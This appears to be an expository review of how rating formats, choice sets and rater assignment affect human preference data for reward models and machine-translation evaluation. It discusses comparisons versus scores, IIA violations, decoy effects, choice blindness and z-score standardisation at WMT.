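The strongest recent result in favour of comparisons comes from *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), in which 51 practising lawyers judged answers to 30 legal tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the answers at three intended levels of quality. Each lawyer alternated between formats, scoring three answers in turn against a detailed checklist written by legal experts on one task and comparing three answers in pairs on the next.

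The answer with the higher intended quality won 66.9% of direct comparisons. It received the higher checklist score only 54.2% of the time, counting ties as half. Comparisons took a median of 1.9 minutes, against 4.7 for the checklist. When all the judgements on each task were pooled, their rank correlation with the intended order averaged 0.908 for comparisons and 0.150 for the checklist.

The pooled figures make the difference look larger than it is for a single judgement. Each task had about 17 comparisons for each pair of quality levels. If each judgement is independent and has a 67% chance of being right, the majority of 17 is right more than 90% of the time, but pooling helps much less when each judgement is barely better than chance.

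Several things besides context could have caused the gap. A checklist differs from an overall score, and this one may have missed the qualities that varied, since about three-quarters of the comparisons on individual criteria were ties. The lawyers also scored three answers to the same task one after another, so their scores were not free of context either.

Length complicates the comparison further, because the better answers were usually longer. Yang and colleagues collected 300 more comparisons after rewriting the weaker answer to reverse which one was longer. They estimate that about 66% of the preference advantage over chance was associated with length. Without that part, the success rate for comparisons would be about 56%, close to the checklist's 54%. This adjustment may be too harsh, because a longer legal answer can be better for good reasons, and length might also have contributed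 to the checklist's result.

### When every answer is bad

Comparisons are protected against drift in raters' standards, but they don't record how good either answer is, so a choice between two terrible answers looks the same in the data as a choice between two excellent ones. Kreutzer, Riezler and Lawrence make this case for scores, which show how good each answer is as well as which is better.

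In one example from Bansal and colleagues, the task was to write a question containing a blank to fill in, and neither answer had a blank. Raters who saw the answers alone complained about the broken instructions and gave them average scores of about 4 and 2. Two of the three people who compared the answers preferred the one with the lower score. One of them explained that it had managed to make a riddle, while the other answer was "kind of boring in comparison". A fault that both answers share can't help anyone choose between them, so raters may focus on something else. The resulting training pair records only that the riddle was preferred, and omits that both answers lacked a blank.

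HelpSteer2-Preference let raters mark that neither answer was valid if both were so bad that picking a winner was pointless. Wang and colleagues excluded those judgements because the Bradley-Terry loss cannot be applied to them. The same raters could still use their helpfulness scores to record how bad the answers were.

A reward model trained on helpfulness scores usually predicts values between 0 and 4, where 0 means "not helpful" and 4 means "perfectly helpful", so a developer can set a minimum and reject all ten answers to a prompt if they all score below it. The best Bradley-Terry model, which was trained on comparisons, gave scores from −33.50 to 2.65 on RewardBench, and these scores have no fixed meaning. A developer can use them to pick the best of ten answers but not to judge whether that answer is good.

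Scores have this advantage only to the extent that raters compare each answer with something outside the set. The listeners in the speech tests did this only partly.

A developer can also collect scores and derive comparisons from them later. *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026) describes doing this with scientists' scores for AI-generated hypotheses. The researchers paired hypotheses only within the set of five that the same scientist had evaluated, so a scientist's general severity cancels out, and the original scores can still be used to judge the overall level. Even with severity removed, the best model's accuracy on held-out pairs was only about 61%.

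### Scoring first and comparing later

Goldberger and Rudi (2026), in *Selecting the Best Few with Human Evaluators*, propose choosing the format afresh for every judgement. Their method looks for the best few items in a large pool on a limited budget, using thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings and pairwise comparisons. It assumes that each item i has a true value θᵢ, and that

P(thumbs-up for i) = Φ(β₀(θᵢ − θ₀))

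P(i preferred to j) = Φ(β₁(θᵢ − θⱼ))

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns a difference into a probability. β₀ and β₁ set how accurate each format is, and θ₀ is the standard an item must meet to get a thumbs-up. After each judgement, the method updates its estimates and requests the rating or comparison that should reduce selection errors most relative to its cost. Near the end of the budget, it instead requests the judgement that would most improve the selection immediately.

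In simulations, the method used mostly ratings in the first half of the budget, spreading them almost evenly over the pool at first and then concentrating them on the better items. In the second half it used mostly comparisons, mainly between items close to the cut-off. This order makes sense because a few ratings quickly separate good items from bad ones, while random early comparisons waste effort on pairs in which neither item is likely to make the cut-off.

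The benefit of mixing ratings and comparisons depended on how much a comparison cost relative to a rating. Goldberger and Rudi measured the value lost by not selecting the true best items. With ratings alone, the loss was between 1.3 and 16 times as large as with the mixture. When a comparison cost twice as much as a rating, comparisons alone did about as well as the mixture. When it rose to three times the cost of a rating, the loss grew by 57–167% with comparisons alone and by 43–88% with the mixture. Spending half the budget on ratings and then the other half on comparisons was often nearly as good as the adaptive method.

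These experiments used simulated raters rather than people. The simulated raters were right 75% of the time with ratings and 85% with comparisons, but the human evidence on translations gives little reason to assume that comparisons are always more accurate. Only ratings carry information about the average quality of the pool. The method doesn't count this as an advantage because the average doesn't affect which items are best, but a developer who needs to know whether any of the answers are good enough to use would want that information.

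Context would enter this model through θ₀, the rater's standard. Goldberger and Rudi tested raters whose standards were half a standard deviation of item quality above or below the assumed one. An average item gets a thumbs-up from about 69% of the lenient raters and 31% of the strict ones. The formula for comparisons does not contain θ₀. Across their tests of wrong assumptions about standards and accuracy, the loss was usually between 9% lower and 27% higher than with correct assumptions. But the standards in these tests did not depend on what a rater had just seen. If they did, raters would become stricter as the method concentrated on the better items, and would hold the best candidates to a higher standard than the rest of the pool.

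## Adding a third answer: do choices depend on the set?

A rater who prefers answer A to answer B might choose differently between them when answer C is added. The usual choice models rule this out by assuming independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA), which means adding an option does not change the relative odds of choosing the others.

### The same odds in every set

Formally, IIA requires that for any two answers x and y, and any two sets S and T that contain them both,

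P(x from S) / P(y from S) = P(x from T) / P(y from T)

The Bradley-Terry model extends to larger sets through the logit formula, in which

P(x from S) = exp(r(x)) / (sum of exp(r(z)) over every answer z in S)

With two answers in the set, this is the Bradley-Terry formula. Dividing P(x from S) by P(y from S) cancels the sum and leaves exp(r(x) − r(y)), which is the same whatever else is in the set. IIA therefore follows from giving each answer one fixed score and using this formula. It also constrains data with only pairs, because the odds have to multiply. If raters choose A over B by 2 to 1 and B over C by 2 to 1, they must choose A over C by 4 to 1.

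Xu, Dong and colleagues (2024) use a small example in *RLHF and IIA* to show why the assumption is implausible for text. An answer has to guess someone's favourite pet, and half of the raters love dogs and half love cats. Cat lovers pick at random between "cat" and "feline" because the words mean the same thing.

| Answers offered | Source of choices | Dog | Cat | Feline |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
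| Dog, cat | Raters and logit model | 1/2 | 1/2 | |
| Dog, cat, feline | Logit model with equal scores | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Dog, cat, feline | Raters | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 |

The odds of "dog" against "cat" among the raters rise from 1:1 to 2:1, even though no rater's preference between the pets has changed, because those who prefer cats now split their votes between two near-identical answers. Near-duplicates are common in language, and several answers sampled from the same model will often make the same point in slightly different words.

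### How a split vote rewards the less popular answer

Suppose 60% of people prefer one kind of answer and 40% prefer another. A set contains two answers of the more popular kind and one of the other. The two popular answers split the 60%, getting 30% of the choices each, and the third answer gets 40%. A logit model can match these figures only by scoring the third answer ln(0.4/0.3), or 0.29 points, higher than each of the others. A language model trained on those scores would learn to produce the kind of answer that most people like less. If raters had seen one answer of each kind, the more popular one would have scored higher by ln(0.6/0.4), or 0.41 points.

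Xu and colleagues work out when this reversal happens if the sets come from the language model itself and the reward model gives one score to each kind of answer. Let q be the share of the language model's answers that are of the popular kind, and k the number of answers in each set. With enough data, training favours the unpopular kind if the share of people who prefer the popular kind is below

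(q − q^k) / (1 − q^k − (1 − q)^k)

With q = 0.8, the formula gives these thresholds:

| Answers in each set | Support the popular kind needs |
| --- | --- |
| 2 | 50% |
| 3 | 60% |
| 4 | 66% |
| 9 | 77% |

The popular kind of answer needs more support in larger sets because more answers of that kind compete with each other. The support needed is even higher when the language model produces mostly popular answers. If the model produced both kinds equally often, the threshold would be 50% for any size of set.

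Xu and colleagues also trained real reward models on answers to a single question, whether Oppenheimer won a Nobel Prize. GPT-3.5 gave short answers and GPT-4 gave more informative ones. GPT-4 also acted as the raters, with instructions that favoured informative answers 70% of the time. When each set had one answer from each model, the reward model picked the preferred answer in about 70% of test pairs. When each set had one GPT-3.5 answer and three GPT-4 answers, its accuracy fell below 50%. This is expected, because three GPT-4 answers sharing 70% of the choices get about 23% each, less than the 30% for the GPT-3.5 answer. The experiment used one question and no human raters, so it demonstrates the fault in the model but doesn't show how often human data trigger it.

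Standard practice largely avoids this fault because most raters see only two answers. InstructGPT's raters saw up to nine, but they ranked the whole set, and the researchers split each ranking into pairs. In the example above, 60% of raters would rank both popular answers above the unpopular one, so each pairing of a popular answer with the unpopular one would favour the popular answer by 60 to 40. The risk is greatest when a developer asks raters only for the best of several answers and fits a logit model to their choices.

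### When a worse option changes someone's mind

If everyone's preferences stay fixed, adding an option can't increase the number of votes for any existing option. If an existing option's share rises by more than chance would explain, that is a sign that some people have changed their choice.

In the attraction effect, people choose an option more often when they also see a similar but inferior one, called a decoy. *Deviations of rational choice* describes an experiment in which Simonson and Tversky offered people $6 or a nice pen, and 36% took the pen. Another group was also offered a plain pen. Only 2% chose it, but the share who took the nice pen rose to 46%.

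In the compromise effect, an option becomes more popular because a new option makes it the middle choice. Suppose raters are evenly split between a one-line answer and a one-paragraph answer. Adding a two-page answer might change the shares to 20% for the line, 60% for the paragraph and 20% for the two pages. In this invented example, the odds of choosing the paragraph over the line triple because the paragraph now seems moderate.

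Frederick, Lee and Baskin (2014), in *The Limits of Attraction*, found that the attraction effect depended heavily on how the options were presented, though marketing researchers had long regarded it as large and reliable. In 19 studies with drinks, photographs and other options not described entirely by numbers, they found no such effect. They then offered the same kinds of choices in two forms. In the table, the target is the option that the decoy resembles.

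| Choice | How people saw one attribute | Target's share without decoy | Target's share with decoy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gambles, first study | Probability as a number | 14% | 28% |
| Gambles, first study | Probability as part of a wheel | 24% | 26% |
| Gambles, second study | Probability as a number | 21% | 37% |
| Gambles, second study | Probability as part of a wheel | 34% | 35% |
| Televisions | Picture quality as a number | 33% | 57% |
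| Televisions | Picture quality as a photo | 53% | 35% |

When they repeated the study with about 4,000 people, the contrast between numbers and photos recurred, but the fall in the last row did not. They also failed to replicate five published demonstrations with more realistic options, including two by Simonson and Tversky. The pen figures are therefore a useful illustration of the effect but not strong evidence for it.

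Range effects could explain part of the attraction effect, but not all of it. In the first gamble study, people chose between a 73% chance of $197 and the target, a 28% chance of $516. The decoy, a 23% chance of $507, widened the range of probabilities and so raised the target's range value on probability from 0 to 0.10. In the second study, the decoy had the same probability as the target and a prize between the other two, so it widened neither the range of probabilities nor the range of prizes, but the target still gained 16 points.

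Later work has also found the effect without numbers. Hasan, Liu and colleagues (2025) settled their design with a journal before testing choices between apartments described by numbers or by graphs (*A registered report on presentation factors that influence the attraction effect*). They found an attraction effect across the conditions. Its strength depended on the order of the options and on whether people saw numbers or graphs, but not on whether the layout grouped the information by apartment or by attribute.

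An average can also hide people who react in opposite ways. *Attraction to similar options* reports an experiment in which 38 people chose the target 52% of the time on average, where 50% would mean no effect. Individual rates ranged from 38% to 68%. Only seven people differed significantly from 50%, and two of them favoured the competitor.

The choice of decoy may explain some of the conflicting results. *The attraction effect in perceptual decision-making* argues that the effect requires a decoy that is clearly worse than one option but not clearly worse than the other. Written answers used as decoys may often fail this condition, because an answer with factual errors tends to look worse than all the others.

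### The missing test on human raters

No published experiment appears to have shown human raters the same two AI answers with and without a decoy. The consumer studies suggest that any attraction effect would be smaller when raters only read the answers than when they also see numerical scores for accuracy and clarity, but this is a guess based on studies of televisions and gambles. Nobody seems to have measured the compromise effect in ratings of AI answers either.

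Researchers have run the test on AI judges, with mixed results. *Irrelevant Alternatives Bias Large Language Model Hiring Decisions* (2024) found attraction effects when GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 chose between job candidates. The size of the bias depended on how the decoy's qualifications compared with the target's, and a decoy that was worse than both candidates had little influence.

A newer paper, *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?* (2026), found a different pattern when it added one option to classification tasks for Jev, a model that selects from a list. On a set of banking questions, an ordinary extra option changed Jev's top choice in 5–6% of cases, and a near-copy of an existing option changed it in 15%. In close cases, the rates were 14–16% and 31%.

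When the new option resembled the wrong answer and came last, the log-odds moved 0.10 towards the right answer, which multiplies the odds by about 1.1. An attraction effect would have moved them the other way. The similar option apparently took probability from the wrong answer, as "feline" does from "cat". Overall accuracy hardly changed. These tasks have correct labels, so they are an imperfect guide to judgements of taste, and an AI judge may not react to a third option as a person would.

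### New winners without new opinions

A reward model's scores can depend on the set of answers even when raters see only pairs and nobody changes their mind. Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025), in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery*, give an example with five people and three colours. Two rank red first, green second and blue last, and the other three rank blue first, red second and green last.

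Suppose five people choose between red and blue, and blue wins by 3 to 2. A Bradley-Terry model trained on that pair alone scores blue higher. Now suppose each person also compares each colour with green, and red wins 7 comparisons in all, blue 6 and green 2. When every pair appears equally often, the Bradley-Terry model ranks options by their number of wins, so red gets the highest score.

| Comparison | Share of people who prefer the first | Fitted probability |
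| --- | --- | --- |
| Red over blue | 40% | 58% |
| Red over green | 100% | 82% |
| Blue over green | 60% | 78% |

The choices between red and blue are the same as before, but the model's ranking of the two has reversed because a single score for each colour cannot match all three comparisons. This violates IIA in the slightly different sense used in voting theory, where a group's ranking of two options should depend only on how its members rank those two.

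Near-duplicates can make this worse. If the data include a second shade of green that everyone sees as identical to the first, red has 12 wins and blue has 9, so red's lead grows from 1 win to 3. *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (2025) defines a training method as robust if adding near-copies of existing answers barely changes the reward function, and proves that one training method is not robust. The paper acknowledges that a change may be desirable when the original dataset was unrepresentative.

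Maura-Rivero and colleagues propose replacing the single scores with a maximal lottery, which gives each answer a probability of being produced. No other answer or mixture of answers would beat this lottery, on average, in a majority vote. In the example it always produces blue, with or without green. If three people's preferences form a perfect cycle, it produces each colour a third of the time. In controlled experiments, methods that approximate maximal lotteries were less affected by irrelevant alternatives than standard RLHF was.

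Blue is not clearly the right winner. Adding green shows that everyone ranks red first or second, while two of the five people rank blue last. A developer who wants to avoid answers that many users dislike might reasonably prefer red. The problem with the Bradley-Terry model is that the winner depends on which comparisons happen to be in the dataset, not on a choice anyone made.

Developers would need different remedies for these three kinds of dependence. They can merge near-duplicates before fitting a model, or model groups of raters separately if the raters disagree. Neither step helps if a third answer changes an individual's judgement. An experimenter could test for this by showing the same people the same pair several times, sometimes with the third answer and sometimes without.

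### Preferences that people form as they answer

It is easier to understand why context affects a person's judgement if the person had no settled preference beforehand. Psychologists use the term "constructed preference" for one that people form during the task from whatever considerations come to mind. Another answer on the screen could supply some of those considerations.

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that many of the judgements used in RLHF are constructed in this way, and that others are non-attitudes, responses from people who have no preference but have to enter something. In PRISM, a dataset in which people scored chatbot answers, they compared the scores that the same person gave to nearly identical exchanges. The scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100 in 136 of 683 comparisons, and in 44 of those 136 the exchanges were identical. One person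 scored the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. Another scored a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 on one occasion and 54 on another, perhaps because it seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second.

The researchers classified 25 of the 44 cases as non-attitudes and 14 as constructed preferences. They had selected these cases for their inconsistency, so the proportions don't apply to ratings in general. A non-attitude is also hard to tell from a careless click, though Ghafouri and colleagues point out that inconsistencies persisted among people who passed attention checks.

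In PluriHarms, a dataset of harm ratings, 16.7% of the ratings of equivalent requests with different wording were more than 30 points apart. Less consistent raters also gave lower harm ratings, and removing them changed the majority verdict for 18.6% of prompts. The link between inconsistency and lower ratings may be partly arithmetic, because someone who rates almost everything near 100 has little room to be inconsistent. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether removing such raters would improve a reward model.

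Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tested whether people notice when someone reverses their choice. Fifty online workers each compared 20 pairs of AI answers. After half of the choices, they had to explain their decision on a page that normally showed only the answer they had picked. On four of those pages, the experiment secretly showed the rejected answer instead, under a heading that labeled it as the one they had chosen as better.

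Participants objected to only 9% of the 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 never objected. Earlier experiments with photographs of faces had found similar rates of this choice blindness. One participant, shown the answer they had not chosen, praised it as "specific and accurate", although it described Lucifer as a planet.

Participants probably noticed some of the swaps they did not object to. Two language models coded the explanations and counted a swap as detected only if the participant explicitly mentioned it, so criticism of the displayed answer was not enough. Some explanations described the answer the person had originally chosen. Eleven participants objected at least once, and another nine described the manipulation only in a questionnaire at the end, so 40% showed some awareness of the swaps.

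More importantly, the swap came after the choice, so an ordinary rating project would have recorded the original choice correctly. Participants never saw the two answers together again, so we can't tell from the experiment how many would have chosen differently. It does give developers a reason not to treat a fluent explanation as proof of a firm preference.

Wu also reversed some labels in a large preference dataset before training reward models on it. Reversing 10% of them lowered the smaller model's accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points. Reversing about 16% halved the average gap between that model's scores for chosen and rejected answers, and reversing about 33% halved the larger model's gap. Unstable preferences could therefore weaken a reward model while its accuracy still looked good. But Wu chose these percentages, and the choice-blindness experiment doesn't estimate how many real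 labels are wrong.

A good reply to the more pessimistic reading of this evidence is that a person who constructs a preference afresh each time may still choose A over B on 75% of occasions. The Bradley-Terry model needs only that frequency, which it represents as a lead of about 1.1 points, and it can predict future choices well without assuming that the person already had an opinion. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that this is often the right way to treat constructed preferences, but they object to extending it to people with no preference or to variation that comes from wording and order.

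Context further limits how well a model with one fixed score per answer can fit human choices. Suppose raters choose A over B 75% of the time when they see only those two, but when C is also shown, A gets only 55% of the choices that go to either A or B. Even if both rates are stable, the first implies that A scores 1.1 points higher than B and the second implies a lead of 0.2, so the model can match only one of them.

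### Letting the score depend on the set

The obvious alternative is a model in which an answer's value changes with the other answers. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) propose one such model in *DeepHalo*. It keeps the logit formula but replaces the fixed score r(A) with a value for A in the set S:

u(A, S) = base value of A + effects of each other option + effects of each pair of other options + ...

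A decoy C that favors A raises A's value, and a near-duplicate of A lowers it. In a compromise effect, two extreme options together raise the value of the option between them. The model learns these effects from the options' features, and its builder can limit how many other options can jointly affect an option's value.

In a made-up drinks market, people choose Coke and 7-Up equally often when those are the only options. When Pepsi is added, it gets 49%, Coke falls to 1% and 7-Up stays at 50%, because nearly everyone who wants a cola prefers Pepsi. The odds of Coke against 7-Up drop from 1:1 to 1:50, a change that no set of fixed scores can reproduce. DeepHalo, fitted to simulated choices, recovered Pepsi's negative effect on Coke relative to 7-Up.

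The gains were smaller on real choices. For journeys in London, the average loss on new data was 0.864 with a simple logit model and 0.643 with DeepHalo. RUMnet, a flexible model without context effects, achieved about four-fifths of that improvement, with a loss of 0.683. Most of the benefit evidently came from better use of features such as cost and travel time. Choices between written answers could depend either more or less on context than transport choices do.

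Giving a model access to the other options doesn't ensure that it learns to compare them. *When Should Decision Models Compare Candidates?* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2026) starts with a task that independent scores cannot solve. The median of 2, 5 and 8 is 5, but if 1 replaces 8, the median is 2. A model that scores each number separately ranks 2 and 5 in the same order both times, so it must get one of the medians wrong. Yet a model that saw all the options together picked the median only 36% of the time after ordinary training. With extra training on such tasks, it reached more than 80% on unfamiliar numbers. On five benchmarks for AI agents, separate scoring remained competitive. It did worse at choosing tools but better on some other choices and ratings.

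Scoring a single answer is the harder problem for a reward model. When a set contains only one answer, people always choose it, whatever its quality, so the choice provides no information about its value. Choices from larger sets show only the differences between values. Suppose people choose A and B equally often until C is added, and then choose A twice as often as B. C might have raised A's value by 0.69, or it might have lowered both B's value and its own by 0.69. Both versions give the same choice probabilities in every set, so the data can't distinguish them. Zhang and colleagues therefore estimate only how other options change the difference between two values.

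To assign a single score to an answer, a developer has to decide what to compare it with. Comparing every answer with the same alternative gives consistent scores, but a different alternative might produce a different ranking. Averaging over many typical sets reduces this dependence, but someone has to decide which sets are typical. Scoring each answer among the others the language model produced for the same prompt avoids that decision, but the same answer could then earn a different reward when the others change.

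## Translation evaluation: which outputs each rater sees

The organisers of a rating project decide which outputs each rater sees, and so set much of the context in which each output is judged. Machine translation researchers have studied this decision closely because they often compare a dozen or more systems' translations of the same documents. Much of their data comes from the Conference on Machine Translation (WMT), which runs a yearly competition and ranks the systems by human judgement.

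In WMT's earlier official method, raters ranked five translations of the same sentence. *On the Stability of System Rankings at WMT* (Knowles, 2021) describes a bias that the organisers had noticed by 2011. A system ranked lower if raters often compared it with a human translation, and higher if they often compared it with a poor competitor. In 2017 WMT made direct assessment its main method, in which a rater sees a translation and uses a slider to score, from 0 to 100, how well it preserves the meaning.

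The other main method is Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), in which professional translators mark each error in the text, name its category (such as grammar or mistranslation) and label it minor or major, rather than choosing an overall score. A formula then adds up penalties, so lower scores are better. If a minor error added 1 point and a major one added 5, a translation with two minor errors and one major error would score 7. Raters can still differ in severity, because one may label an error major that another would label minor.

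### When standardising scores removes real differences

WMT corrects direct scores for severity by standardising them, as Kreutzer and colleagues did. With μ and σ for the mean and standard deviation of a rater's scores, a score of x becomes the z-score

z = (x − μ) / σ

After this step, every rater's scores have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Two invented cases show that whether this helps depends on which outputs each rater received.

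| Situation | First rater's scores | Second rater's scores | z-scores for each rater |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Both rate the same three translations, but the second rater is stricter | 70, 80, 90 | 50, 60, 70 | −1, 0, 1 |
| The raters are equally strict, but the second receives worse translations | 70, 80, 90 | 50, 60, 70 | −1, 0, 1 |

The z-scores correctly remove a difference in severity in the first case, but in the second they erase a real difference of 20 points. A translation that deserves 70 then gets a score of −1 from the first rater and 1 from the second. The raw numbers are identical in the two cases, so they can't be used to determine which case applies. As Knowles argues, distinguishing the cases requires some shared basis for comparison.

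Context did not influence the raters in the second case, but standardising their scores created a context effect. Standardising also cannot correct a real context effect like the one in the weak and strong sets, where the average ratings were already almost equal.

In a small batch, even one unusual item can change the z-scores of the others. In an example from Knowles, a translation with a raw score of 50 has a z-score of 0 in a batch scored 25, 50, 50 and 75. If a very bad translation scored 0 replaces the other 50, the z-score rises to 0.39. If a translation scored 100 replaces it instead, the z-score falls to −0.39.

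In 2018, WMT's organisers included the same proportion of translations from every system in each batch of 100, so a harsh rater or an unusual batch affected all systems about equally. In 2019 they began to show sentences in the order of the original document, because some errors are visible only in context. They filled these batches by drawing whole documents at random, and a batch with room for only a few documents cannot include every system.

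For translations out of English in 2020, the share of batches that included a human translation ranged from 8.3% for one language to 73.4% for another. The method was introduced to avoid the bias of relative ranking, but the way scores were calculated brought that bias back. In simulations based on WMT data, Knowles found that the presence of a very good or very bad system could change the ranking of the others.

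### Items that every rater scores

Having all raters score some of the same items can help separate a rater's severity from the quality of the translations. WMT did this in 2022 for six translation directions, with up to 100 shared sentences in each. In *Calibration and context in human evaluation of machine translation*, Knowles and Lo (2024) analysed the scores of the 8 to 17 raters per direction who went on to other work. All the raters for a direction saw the shared sentences in the same order, so neither the translations nor their context can explain the differences between raters' scores.

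Those differences were large. One English–Japanese rater never gave a score below 52, although most others gave some below 25. Another put 98 of 100 scores close to 33, 67 or 100, where the slider had tick marks. A third used only the five scores from 83 to 87.

Standardising can correct the first rater's narrow range, but it preserves the shape of a distribution, so the second rater's scores would still form three clumps. It may make the third rater's scores worse, because their standard deviation is about 0.8. A one-point difference, which on some screens is only about six pixels on the slider, would become about 1.3 standard deviations.

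The raters also disagreed about which translations were better. The median rank correlation between two raters was 0.48 for English–Czech, 0.25 for English–Japanese and 0.14 for English–Chinese. Converting scores to z-scores with one mean and one standard deviation per rater doesn't change how each rater ranked the translations, so it cannot reduce this disagreement.

The shared items make standardising safer. If an organiser calculates each rater's mean and standard deviation from those items alone and applies them to all of that rater's work, a rater who later receives better translations keeps the higher average. WMT had sometimes standardised each batch separately, which can give equal raw scores from the same rater different z-scores. Knowles and Lo found that this usually changed the order of a rater's scores only slightly, but in the most extreme cases the rank correlation between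 raw scores and z-scores fell to 0.76.

Shared segments take up a smaller share of the work when each rater scores more. The median English–Japanese rater scored 800 other segments (usually single sentences), so 100 shared ones made up about 11% of the work. The median English–Chinese rater scored 3,600 others, so the share was below 3%.

Shared items are most useful when raters would otherwise have no outputs in common, as when they work in different languages. In *Consistent Human Evaluation of Machine Translation across Language Pairs* (2022), Licht, Gao and colleagues at Meta wanted to know which of 14 languages their system translated well enough to use. Their raters all knew English, so they all also scored the same 1,000 pairs of English sentences, each with one machine translation and one human translation. The researchers chose pairs that covered a wide range of quality and on which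 earlier raters had agreed.

The correction was a shift. If the agreed average for the shared set was 3.0 and a rater gave it 3.2, the researchers would subtract 0.2 from all of that rater's other scores. In the study itself, they calculated one shift for each language pair. The score for translation from Hindi into English dropped from 4.94 to 4.64 on the five-point scale, just below the corrected score for translation from Portuguese, which had started at 4.61.

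Across both translation directions, human scores correlated with an automatic measure of overlap with a human translation at 0.797 before the shift and 0.854 after it. That measure is a crude standard, as Licht and colleagues acknowledge, but it does not depend on how strict the raters are. The correction also assumes that raters are equally strict when comparing two English sentences and when comparing a translation with its original.

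Shared items can only correct for the standard a rater used when scoring them. Knowles and Lo judged by eye that raters used the scale in much the same way in their later scoring, but left open whether raters would change their standards if the quality of the translations changed. If a rater scored the shared items alongside translations from weak systems, then became stricter when scoring strong ones, the correction would no longer match the rater's standard.

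### One rater for every version of a document

Organisers can also avoid much of the problem by how they assign outputs to raters. Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability*, tested this with nearly 140,000 MQM segment ratings. The ratings covered 181 English documents, which 15 systems translated into German and 13 into Chinese. For each document, the same three professional translators rated every system's output, one output at a time. The researchers could therefore simulate many smaller studies by choosing which of the three translators' ratings to use for each output.

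They compared three ways of grouping the outputs:

- one rater gets every system's output for the same document, an arrangement they call pseudo-side-by-side;
- each rater gets equal numbers of outputs from every system, but possibly for different documents;
- there is no restriction, so a lenient rater may happen to get more outputs from one system than from another.

To judge a design, they asked how often a repeat of the study would support its conclusions. Take any ordered pair of simulated studies with the same design. The second study confirms the first if it ranks the better system higher for every difference that was statistically significant in the first. The difference need not be significant again. Stable ranking probability is then

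SRP = ordered pairs in which the second study confirms the first / all ordered pairs

This measure is strict because a single reversal counts as failure. If a study found ten significant differences and each had an independent 95% chance of recurring in the right direction, all ten would recur only about 60% of the time. However, a study that finds no significant differences always passes, because no repeat can contradict it. That probably mattered little here, because many pairs of systems were so far apart that almost every simulated study could distinguish them.

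Giving one rater all the versions of a document produced the most stable rankings. For English–German, it roughly doubled the stable ranking probability compared with no restriction. Balancing the systems without matching the documents also helped a lot, but generally less. Balancing spreads a rater's overall leniency evenly over the systems, while matching the documents also accounts for leniency that varies with the text, as when a rater dislikes informal style in news reports.

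The results for workload were less clear. Riley and colleagues measured how evenly the raters shared the work by normalised entropy:

−Σ p(r) log p(r) / log R

Here p(r) is rater r's share of the ratings and R is the number of raters. The value is 1 when all raters do the same number of ratings and 0 when one rater does them all. For three raters with shares of 80%, 10% and 10%, it is about 0.58.

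Dividing the documents equally among raters gave more stable rankings for English–German, but dividing them very unequally did so for English–Chinese. The likely reason is that the English–Chinese raters agreed more on how the systems ranked across all their shared documents (an average rank correlation of 0.85, against 0.69 for English–German) but less on how they ranked on single documents (0.29 against 0.40). One person's ratings of many documents were therefore less noisy than a mix of several people's ratings of a few documents each. Riley and colleagues still recommend equal shares, together with clear guidelines and training to reduce such noise.

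They also compared four treatments of the scores. The first left them unchanged. The second multiplied each rater's scores by a constant so that all raters had the same mean. The third then gave more weight to raters who had marked more errors, on the theory that experts rarely mark false errors but often miss real ones. The fourth used z-scores, which gave the most stable rankings. The advantage was often modest when one rater rated all the versions of a document, and larger when there was no grouping.

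This is consistent with the warning about z-scores. The simulated studies assigned outputs to raters at random, so over many items the average quality of the outputs was similar across raters.

With a fixed budget, rating each document once gave consistently more stable results than rating half as many documents twice.

Knowles and Lo had rejected having one person rate every version of the same text, because repeatedly reading the same sentences is tiring. The professionals whose ratings Riley and colleagues used did this, so it is possible, but we cannot tell from the study how it affected their judgement because there was no comparison group that saw only some of the versions.

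The same limit applies to context. All three groupings draw on the same set of ratings, from raters who had every system's output for the document. If a poor translation made the next one look better, that effect is in the ratings whichever ones a simulated study selects. The gain from grouping therefore comes entirely from differences between raters. A context effect shared by all the raters could make the rankings look more stable, since it would recur in every simulated study.

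### The same sentence after a damaged one

Knowles and Lo found a nearly direct test of context in WMT's quality checks. To catch careless raters, the organisers added second copies of some translated documents, with phrases in some sentences replaced by random ones. Raters therefore scored the unaltered sentences twice, once in the original document and once in the altered copy.

In the 2022 data, intact sentences that came before any damaged sentence scored an average of 0.26 points higher in the copy than in the original (2,378 pairs of scores). Intact sentences that came after at least one damaged sentence scored an average of 1.9 points lower (8,924 pairs). The difference between the two groups was statistically significant, but the median change was zero in both, so most of the effect came from a minority of judgements. The effect did not appear for English–Japanese or in similar data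 from 2021.

Range-frequency theory predicts the opposite effect. Raters scored the damaged sentences close to 0, which should have made the intact ones look better. But the sentences belonged to one document, and a garbled sentence can make the next one harder to follow or reduce the reader's trust in the whole translation. This result is therefore a poor guide to how a bad chatbot answer affects the score of the next, unrelated one.

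### Translations side by side

*Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment* (Song, Riley and colleagues, 2025) compared three tasks. Professional translators marked errors in one translation at a time, marked errors in two translations side by side, or saw two and only said which was better. The same three people judged each translation in all three tasks. In the table, agreement means agreement on which translation is better, where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect. Consistency is how often a rater marked a stretch of text as an error in both translations when it appeared in both.

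| | One at a time, marking errors | Side by side, marking errors | Side by side, choosing only |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Agreement, Chinese–English | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| Agreement, English–German | 0.23 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| Consistency, Chinese–English | 26.8% | 67.5% | |
| Consistency, English–German | 45.1% | 78.7% | |
| Ties, Chinese–English | 7.4% | 16.6% | 18.6% |
| Ties, English–German | 6.9% | 11.5% | 16.2% |

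The clearest gain was in consistency. A rater who sees one translation at a time may penalise a mistake in the first and overlook the same mistake in the second, and so give different ratings to two equally good translations. This probably explains why ties were rarer in that task.

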